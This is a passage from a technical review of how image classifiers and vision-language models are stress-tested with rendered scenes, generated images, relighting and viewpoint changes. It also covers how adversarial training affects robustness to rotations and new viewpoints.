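Leclerc and colleagues made the missing comparison when they tested 3DB, the Blender-based tool described earlier. They obtained a 3D model of a studio room and collected physical objects with matching 3D models, some of which they scanned themselves. They rendered the objects in realistic positions in the room and classified the images with ResNet-18. For each object, they picked five scenes the classifier got right and five it got wrong. They recreated all ten in the real room, using a phone app to align the object with the rendering, and photographed them.

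The classifier was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both in 85% of cases. Half of the scenes had been chosen as failures in the renderings, so the expected agreement would be 50% if the renderings did not help predict results on the photographs, whatever the failure rate in the photographs. The renderings were therefore informative. The 85% figure does not show how many of the failures also occurred in the photographs, but the share could be as low as 70% if the classifier was right on the photograph every time it was right on the rendering.

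Agreement was higher for objects with simple, non-metallic surfaces, such as a bowl, a mug and a sandal, than for a hammer and a drill. The researchers had already adjusted the surfaces by hand, because 3D scanning doesn't capture how metallic or reflective a surface is and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour. They suggest that more careful adjustment might raise agreement.

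The agreement 3DB found between rendered scenes and photographs may not hold for stronger searches. 3DB mostly samples scenes to measure average accuracy, and a search for the highest loss would more often find failures caused by rendering errors. 3DB also counted a rendered scene and its photograph as agreeing if the classifier mislabelled both, even if the wrong labels differed.

### Generators learned from photographs

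A renderer needs a 3D model, and good ones are scarce for some subjects. Dong and colleagues' 100 objects, for example, include no animals, whose shapes change as they move. A learned generator can cover such subjects because it is trained on photographs. It is a neural network that takes a list of numbers called a latent code and returns an image, so it can serve as the image-making map g, with the latent code as z.

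A disadvantage of latent codes is that their entries usually have no plain meaning. Changing one may alter the pose, the background and the object together, so the original label may no longer apply. Learned generators also have their own reality gap. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) cites earlier evidence that artefacts people hardly notice can damage the details needed to tell similar classes apart.

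Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, searched the latent codes of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They set the generator to produce a given class, such as the digit 3, and used an evolutionary algorithm to combine and alter latent codes to find images that the classifier labelled as something else. With the better of two scoring rules, the classifier mislabelled 35% of the generated digits and 75% of the generated CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 27% and 55% for a simpler local search with the same number of trials. These are shares of all the images made during the search, so they aren't comparable with attack success rates per test case.

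The researchers say that people could correctly classify all the generated images, but they don't describe how they checked millions of images. Their scoring rule also gives reason to doubt the claim, because it rewards images for which the classifier's two highest probabilities are nearly equal, and so may favour digits that really look halfway between a 3 and a 9.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, generate test images by mixing the latent code of one class with that of another until the classifier's answer changes. An automatic filter removes images that differ too much from the starting image, and human reviewers then judge whether the rest still plausibly show their class. Across the settings they tried, the reviewers accepted only 44% to 80% of the MNIST images and 52% to 68% of the CIFAR-10 images, but 88% to 100%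 for Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Automatic filters of this kind therefore can't replace human judgement.

Moving the latent code towards the average code can make the images more typical of their class:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w is the original code, w̄ is the average code, and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. With ψ = 0.6, the reviewers accepted 80% of the MNIST images, compared with 44% at ψ = 1, which leaves the code unchanged. However, each percentage comes from about 25 images, and the accepted images were less varied.

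Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, used a generator with a layer of named concepts, such as the visible features of a bird. They could add noise to the latent code or switch individual concepts on and off. They kept only images on which two classifiers agreed, and used the shared answer as the reference label. Agreement doesn't show that the label was right, or that it stayed right after a change. Bird species differ in these same features, so switching five of the 15 concepts might make a different label correct.

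### Diffusion models and altered photographs

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. It can also start from a photograph, which gives the search a known object. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes the usual method:

1. Run the steps backwards to find a latent code that reproduces the photograph.
2. Generate the image from this code and compute the classifier's loss.
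3. Carry the gradient back through the denoising steps and adjust the code.
4. Add a penalty that preserves the picture's structure.

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) instead shifts each denoising step towards images that the classifier gets wrong. It uses a map of the important areas of a reference image to carry that image's content into the new one. This helps to preserve the object but doesn't check that the label still applies.

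*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closer to a pixel attack. It encodes a photograph with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator, and changes the code to raise the classifier's loss. A penalty applies wherever a decoded colour value differs from the original by more than 16/255. This penalty protects the label, although it only discourages larger changes and does not forbid them. Attacks computed on ResNet-50 fooled nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself, 89.9% of the time on average. The researchers attribute this to the decoder, which produces smooth changes that affect many classifiers alike. The result concerns changes to the surface form, since the altered picture need not match a possible change of scene.

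An altered image can keep its correct label and still not look like a real photograph. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, asked 346 people to rate whether images looked modified. The images came from three attacks based on diffusion models and three that change colours, and people noticed the changes made by all six. The study did not measure whether the images kept their labels, and an image can look unaltered but no longer match its label. The researchers also found that many papers on such attacks either don't evaluate image quality or rely on automatic measures that predict human judgement poorly.

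### Causal image models and real X-rays

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compares generated medical images with real ones taken under the conditions they simulate. The images come from a causal image model, a generator with separate inputs for known causes of an image's appearance, such as the type of scanner. Given an X-ray, the model infers a latent code for everything else that affects the image. The researchers then change the scanner type, keep the code and generate the image again. The result should show the same patient as a different scanner would have recorded them.

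They trained classifiers on X-rays from one scanner or one sex and measured how performance changed on generated images from the other. They then compared this with the change on real images from the other group, matched for age and for how many patients had pneumonia. They ran a similar test on mammograms. The table gives the correlation between the two changes, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The last column shows the best result from simple edits such as blurring or sharpening:

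| What changed | Causal model | Best simple edit |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Recorded sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | about 0.47 |
| Both, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | lower than 0.69 |

The 0.93 mostly reflects a difference between the two scanners. Performance fell when classifiers moved to one scanner and rose when they moved to the other, and the generated images predicted both changes. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of results ranked correctly minus the share ranked in the wrong order, was only 0.49. If the nine classifiers for each scanner all moved in the predicted direction, pairs that compare one scanner with the other would alone contribute 0.53. The generated images would then have been no better than chance at predicting which classifiers would do best on a given scanner.

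The test also requires images from the new scanner to train the generator, but these images don't need diagnoses. The researchers rely on reusing the latent code to keep each patient's label the same. They leave a check by radiologists to future work, so the agreement with real images is only indirect evidence that the generated images preserve signs of disease.

In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) generate 16 versions of each chest X-ray, combining two sexes with eight ages from 20 to 90, and record the highest loss as the worst case. Their generator takes the disease as a separate input, which they hold fixed to preserve the label. For an ordinary classifier, the average loss was 0.444 on the original images, 0.594 over all generated versions and 1.852 over the worst version of each image. The increase could come from the classifier's sensitivity to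 age and sex, flaws in the generated images, or both.

The researchers tested their measures by making classifiers more biased in nine steps and counting the steps at which each measure rose. Over three repeats, the average loss on the generated versions rose at a mean of 8.66 steps, the worst-case loss at 7.33 and the loss on the original images at 6.33. The worst case may have been less reliable than the average because it depends on a single generated image, which may be faulty. The researchers recommend validating the generator and also testing on outside data.

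*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) avoids a learned generator because it can be hard to tell whether a changed image reveals something about the classifier, the generator or the search. Its method finds the parts of images that lead the classifier to a positive answer and transfers them into another image, within a region the user can choose. This makes it easier to trace a changed answer to the classifier, but the method tests evidence the classifier already uses and doesn't simulate a new scanner or an older patient.

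## Does robustness to pixel changes carry over to scene changes, and can training supply it?

Tests so far give little evidence that adversarial training against pixel attacks also helps a network cope with a turned object or a moved camera. Training directly on images with these changes works better, although the gains are often much smaller on new kinds of test images.

### Rotated and shifted photographs

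Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid of rotations and shifts on networks trained to resist pixel attacks. They also ran it with shifts alone and rotations alone, which helps to explain the combined results given earlier:

| Network | Unaltered | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, trained against pixel attacks | 98.65% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |
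| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against pixel attacks | 80.21% | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% |

On MNIST, training against pixel changes hardly affected accuracy under rotation, but it made the network far more sensitive to shifts. Moving the digit by up to 3 pixels in each direction could cause an error on about two-thirds of the digits, compared with one in ten for the ordinary network.

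On CIFAR-10, pixel training made little difference to robustness against shifts and rotations. The pixel-trained network was 12 points less accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered images. Of the images it classified correctly when unaltered, it still classified 74% correctly under shifts and 26% under rotations, compared with 71% and 27% for the ordinary network. It did somewhat better when shifts and rotations were combined, at 7.5% compared with 3.0%, but its overall accuracy was still very low, at 6.02%.

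The researchers also combined pixel attacks with rotations and shifts, and found that the losses in accuracy roughly added up. They call the two kinds of robustness "largely orthogonal", meaning that one is a poor guide to the other. On ImageNet, they did not test a network trained to resist pixel attacks.

### New viewpoints

Dong and colleagues used ViewFool, their search for misleading viewpoints, to build a fixed test set called ImageNet-V. It has 10,000 images of 100 3D models on a white background, seen from viewpoints found by targeting an ordinary ResNet-50. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested were right on 70% to 80% of ordinary views, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%. That score came from ViT-H, a large vision transformer whose training had included filling in hidden parts of images.

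Three of the 40 classifiers were ResNet-50s trained against pixel attacks of different strengths. They did poorly, even though the viewpoints should have favoured them over the ordinary ResNet-50, which the viewpoints were chosen to fool. ImageNet-V is probably too easy a test for the other classifiers, because a search aimed at each of them would find worse viewpoints.

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compares random viewpoints with worst-case ones. Random viewpoints fooled a ResNet-50 64% of the time and Swin-B, a transformer, 20% of the time. Viewpoints found by searching against each network separately fooled them 92% and 74% of the time, so the transformer's advantage shrank from 44 percentage points to 18. The paper also introduces ImageNet-V+, which has about 100,000 images of 1,000 objects. The best of 40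 classifiers scored 29.37% on it, and training against pixel changes again did not help.

A more direct comparison comes from Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Omniview-Tuning*. They used LLaVA, a chat model that receives pictures through the image encoder of CLIP. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for the rest of the model to use. The researchers replaced CLIP's encoder with TeCoA or FARE, two versions trained to resist pixel attacks, and asked LLaVA to describe pictures. The table shows how often the description of the 7-billion-parameter model matched the object's label under the strictest scoring:

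| Image encoder | Ordinary photographs | Rendered objects | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.1% | 46.7% | 20.4% |
| TeCoA | 41.9% | 26.3% | 8.7% |
| FARE | 42.1% | 35.2% | 12.7% |

The pixel-trained encoders scored about two points lower on ordinary photographs, but they lost 57% and 38% of the original score on ImageNet-V+. Misleading viewpoints don't explain all of that loss, because both encoders also did much worse on the general set of rendered objects. However, TeCoA also lowered the score on photographs of objects in unusual poses, from 46.4% to 36.1%, and the difference between rendered images and photographs can't explain that drop.

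### Why pixel robustness may not carry over

The striped wall in the second section shows that even a one-pixel shift can take an image far outside the pixel norm ball. Training only inside the ball never includes such a change. This explains why pixel training doesn't guarantee robustness to shifts, but not why it made shifts so much more harmful on MNIST.

A toy example shows how the two kinds of robustness can conflict. Suppose a classifier has to detect whether a row of black pixels contains a bright dot, one pixel wide with a value of 1. The dot is normally at pixel 50. Classifier A adds up pixels 47 to 53 and outputs "dot" if the sum is above 0.5. Classifier B applies the same threshold to pixel 50 alone.

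| | A: seven pixels | B: one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per pixel it always withstands | about 0.07 | about 0.5 |
| Largest shift it withstands | 3 pixels | none |

An attacker can make A report a dot in an empty row by raising all seven pixels by 0.08, which brings their sum to 0.56. B easily withstands this attack. But if the dot moves by one pixel, A still finds it and B misses it. Training against pixel attacks with ε = 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, would favour B over A. This may be why the MNIST network became sensitive to shifts, but that is only a conjecture, though the fall from 89.80% to 34.13% is consistent with it.

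Another conjecture is that pixel training pushes a network towards features that survive faint noise, such as bold outlines. A chair's outline changes a great deal when the chair turns. The experiments above can't confirm this conjecture because they measure accuracy, not which features a network relies on.

The training data probably matter too. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's photographs mostly show common poses, because people took them, and their search for the most similar training images gave this some support. Training on pixel changes alters the photographs slightly but adds no new poses. Collecting more photographs from the web helps only somewhat. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open version of CLIP trained on 2 billion captioned images, scored 83.2% on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and 44.2% on ImageNet-V+.

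### Training on rotations and shifts

If pixel training doesn't supply robustness to rotation, the obvious alternative is to train on rotated images. Engstrom and colleagues tried two ways of doing so. One applied a random rotation and shift to every training image. The other drew ten random combinations for each image and trained on the one with the highest loss, which made training about six times as slow. The table gives accuracy under the grid search, and for ImageNet also the accuracy on unaltered photographs:

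| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% | 75.96% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.79% | 58.90% | 32.90% | 65.96% |
| Worst of 10 | 97.32% | 69.17% | 52.76% | 76.14% |

Training with random transformations produced most of the gain on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under the grid search by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 10 points. The network did slightly better on randomly rotated photographs (68.60%) than on upright ones, which suggests that its training included too few upright images.

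Worst-of-10 training gained 21 points on ImageNet without lowering ordinary accuracy. The network probably learns more from each image this way because it is much more likely to misclassify the worst of ten draws than a single draw.

The researchers then had the network classify several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each test image and used the most common label. Together with worst-of-10 training, this raised accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

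These gains were on photographs that the networks hadn't seen in training. But the test used the same kind and range of changes as the training, so it doesn't show that learning to handle rotations in the image plane would help with an object that turns in depth. Even after worst-of-10 training, the grid search caused errors on 31% of the ImageNet test photographs that the network had classified correctly when they were upright.

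### Training on poses of 3D objects

Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs plus misclassified poses of their 30 objects. They then measured its errors on random poses of those objects and of seven new objects from the same classes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Errors on the new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Confident errors on the training objects | 87.8% | 1.9% |
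| Confident errors on the new objects | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The network had learned to recognise particular objects. The training set had only one fire engine, so the network could rely on that engine's exact colours and markings, which wouldn't help with a different fire engine. The training made the network less confident in its mistakes on new objects, but it still made most of them.

The 6.7% also weakens the earlier objection that many random poses are too hard for anyone, since the pictures evidently contain enough information to tell the 30 objects apart. Telling them apart is easier than naming an unfamiliar object, though, so the objection still partly applies to the new objects.

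Ruan and colleagues used far more objects in their method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training, or VIAT. They collected 1,000 3D models from 100 ImageNet classes and used nine models per class for training and one for testing. VIAT looks for the network weights that give the lowest value of

sum over objects of max over p [ average of L(f(g(v)), y) + λ · H(p) ]

The part inside the sum is ViewFool's objective, which rewards a distribution p of camera viewpoints v for a high loss and a wide spread. Training alternates between finding bad viewpoints and teaching the network to handle them. A full search for every object in every round would take too long, so the method makes three changes:

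- It represents p as a mixture of 15 normal distributions instead of one, because an object can have several separate groups of bad viewpoints.
- After the first round, it repeats the search for only one object per class in each round.
- It sometimes trains on an object from viewpoints found for another object of the same class. The bad viewpoints for different sofas, for example, were much alike.

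The table gives accuracy under the VIAT search for misleading viewpoints. Ordinary photographs from the same 100 classes are in the last two columns:

| Training | ResNet-50, misleading views | ViT-B/16, misleading views | ResNet-50, photographs | ViT-B/16, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 8.98% | 29.10% | 85.60% | 92.88% |
| Plus common views | 19.30% | 46.48% | 85.76% | 92.78% |
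| Plus random views | 33.52% | 67.34% | 85.82% | 92.78% |
| VIAT with ViewFool's single distribution | 58.75% | 82.03% | 85.66% | 92.70% |
| VIAT with the mixture | 59.61% | 83.13% | 85.70% | 92.56% |

VIAT raised accuracy by more than 50 points for both networks and left accuracy on photographs almost unchanged. Random views alone produced about half of the gain for ResNet-50 and 70% for ViT-B/16. Similarly, random lighting produced over half of the gain in Liu and colleagues' training experiment. Using the mixture instead of a single distribution added only about one point.

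Unlike Alcorn and colleagues' training, this worked on new objects, probably in part because it used nine objects per class instead of one. But the test relied on the same family of searches as the training, so it may have missed failures that another method would find. In Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST results, a network's accuracy was 81% under one search and 1% under a better one. Testing a dense grid of viewpoints around a few test objects would help check for missed failures.

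The gains were also much smaller on other collections. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Test set | Photographs only | Plus random views | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V | 28.15% | 32.83% | 38.96% |
| MIRO (objects from many angles) | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% |
| CO3D (frames from videos of objects) | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% |
| ObjectNet (household objects in unusual poses) | 35.92% | 36.02% | 37.39% |

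On videos of five kinds of everyday objects, the gain ranged from 0.45 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras. These results may fall short of the 50-point gain partly because VIAT trains on renderings, which differ from real images. These collections also contain fewer views chosen to be misleading, so there was less room for improvement.

In the paper's most striking comparison, on ImageNet-V+, a VIAT-trained ViT-B/16 scored 75.49% and the best ordinary classifier scored 29.37%. This gap probably overstates the benefit of VIAT. The 1,000 objects in ImageNet-V+ come from the same 100 classes as the VIAT collection and appear to be the same objects, most of which VIAT had used for training. The VIAT network also had only 100 labels to choose from, while standard ImageNet classifiers have 1,000. A longer version of the paper, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial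 Training* (2023), adds a way to certify viewpoint robustness and uses it to compare VIAT with ordinary training.

### Training CLIP on many views

Ruan and colleagues estimate that VIAT takes about 400 hours on a graphics processor to train a ResNet-50 on 1,000 objects, so it would be hard to scale up to models like CLIP. Omniview-Tuning therefore prepares all its images in advance. The researchers gathered 4.6 million images of about 95,000 objects, some rendered and some from videos, and used another model to write the captions. Because that model also described the same object differently from different angles, they gave it the correct category each time.

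CLIP is trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Omniview-Tuning adds a second aim, that different views of one object should have similar embeddings as well:

1. Compute the embeddings of all the available views of an object.
2. Find their centre, giving more weight to views that have close neighbours.
3. Pick the five views farthest from the centre.
4. Train the encoder to match images with captions and to move those five views closer to the centre.

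Step 3 searches a finite list of existing pictures for the worst case. It needs no renderer during training, but it can't find a bad viewpoint that none of the pictures show.

The table gives accuracy before and after the training for three sizes of OpenCLIP, from smallest to largest:

| Test set | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ | 37.1% → 59.5% | 44.2% → 61.7% | 53.2% → 69.8% |
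| ImageNet-V | 54.4% → 61.9% | 58.1% → 65.4% | 65.7% → 72.2% |
| MIRO | 33.0% → 35.4% | 34.6% → 42.4% | 42.3% → 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% → 65.0% | 77.0% → 69.0% | 83.7% → 79.2% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, toys and other depictions) | 61.0% → 50.3% | 64.9% → 57.0% | 74.5% → 71.3% |

Like VIAT's gains, the gains of 17 to 22 points on ImageNet-V+ are suspect because the training pictures include the VIAT collection. The gains of about 7 points on ImageNet-V are more reliable. MetaCLIP, a stronger version of CLIP, benefited less, and its largest model lost 1.7 points on MIRO.

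The loss of accuracy is also larger than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports an average loss of 2.6 points for the smallest OpenCLIP on unusual images that don't involve viewpoint. That average includes a loss of 10.7 points on ImageNet-R and a gain of 8 on another test set, but leaves out a loss of 10.8 points on CIFAR-100. Larger models lost less.

The new encoder raised LLaVA's share of correct descriptions on ImageNet-V+ from 20.4% to 26.4%, whereas the two pixel-trained encoders lowered it.

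### Lighting tests on vision-language models

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, have replaced fixed-label classifiers in many uses. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) describes its method as the first systematic test of their robustness to lighting changes. The method alters a photograph's lighting through the latent space of a network that reconstructs lit scenes, which keeps the lighting closer to what is physically possible than editing the pixels would.

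Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, compared this relighting with their own test on the same 300 photographs. Their test adds one coloured triangle of light and uses a gradient-free search over nine parameters for its position, size, shape and colour. Four versions of CLIP had to choose among 80 labels:

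| Model | Unaltered | Relit photograph | Triangle of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 46% | 29% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 51% | 11% |

The triangle covers at most about 5% of the picture and is half transparent, so people could presumably still name most of the objects. However, the main test blends a flat triangle into the photograph, whereas a triangle of real light would bend over surfaces and mix with their colours. The test is therefore closer to adding a see-through adversarial patch than to changing the scene.

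Zhao and colleagues also projected such triangles onto physical objects and filmed them. Some models misclassified many frames, but OpenAI CLIP, which did worst on the edited photographs, was among the less affected on the videos. Results on edited photographs may therefore be a poor guide to which model is most robust to real light.

The altered photographs also caused errors in chat models that hadn't been part of the search. With GPT-4 as the judge, the share of correct answers to questions about the pictures fell from 68% to 24% for LLaVA-1.5, from 64% to 26% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 68% to 15% for InstructBLIP. These models use the same image encoders as some of the CLIP versions, which probably explains why the errors carried over.

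How much of such damage comes from the lighting itself? Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, give a partial answer. Their method relights a photograph with a diffusion model guided by a reference picture, a smooth pattern of light specified by a few colours and a direction. It can adjust these few parameters, or change the pixels of the reference picture freely. The researchers measured the effect on BLIP-2's captions with CIDEr, a score for similarity to captions written by people:

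| What the search changed | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.330 |
| Lighting parameters | 1.136 |
| Pixels of the reference picture | 0.868 |
| Both | 0.811 |

Changing both the lighting parameters and the individual pixels of the light pattern reduced BLIP's question-answering accuracy from 86.54% to 58.26%. The lighting parameters alone caused just over a third of that drop. The rest required control over many separate pixels of the light pattern, which is close to a pixel attack passed through a relighting program.

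### Pixel attacks on newer models

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested pixel attacks on four newer models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, FastVLM-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision. The attacks changed each colour value by up to 0.05, about three times the usual limit for ImageNet. A language model judged that 93.0% to 99.8% of the altered images received a description that no longer matched the original one. Repeating the test with random noise of the same size would show how often this judge rejects a description for reasons other than the attack.

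Making a model describe some other chosen picture was much harder. It worked for 2.0% of images with Phi-3.5-Vision and 41.2% with Granite-Vision.

These results can't show whether models are more vulnerable to pixel changes or lighting changes. The lighting tests mostly used models from 2021 to 2024, while the pixel test used four models from 2024 and 2025. The tests also used different photographs, tasks and limits on the size of the changes. A fair comparison would run both searches on the same model and photographs, and have people check that the changes don't alter the right answer.

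These models are also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, apart from some larger versions of LLaVA. Larger models have improved at tasks that involve several viewpoints, at least on average. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) tested 15 Claude, Gemini and GPT models on questions that require combining several views of a 3D scene. In one three-dimensional setting, accuracy ranged from 2.0% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 63.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The questions don't adapt to each model's mistakes, so the scores don't measure the models' accuracy on the worst viewpoints a search could find.
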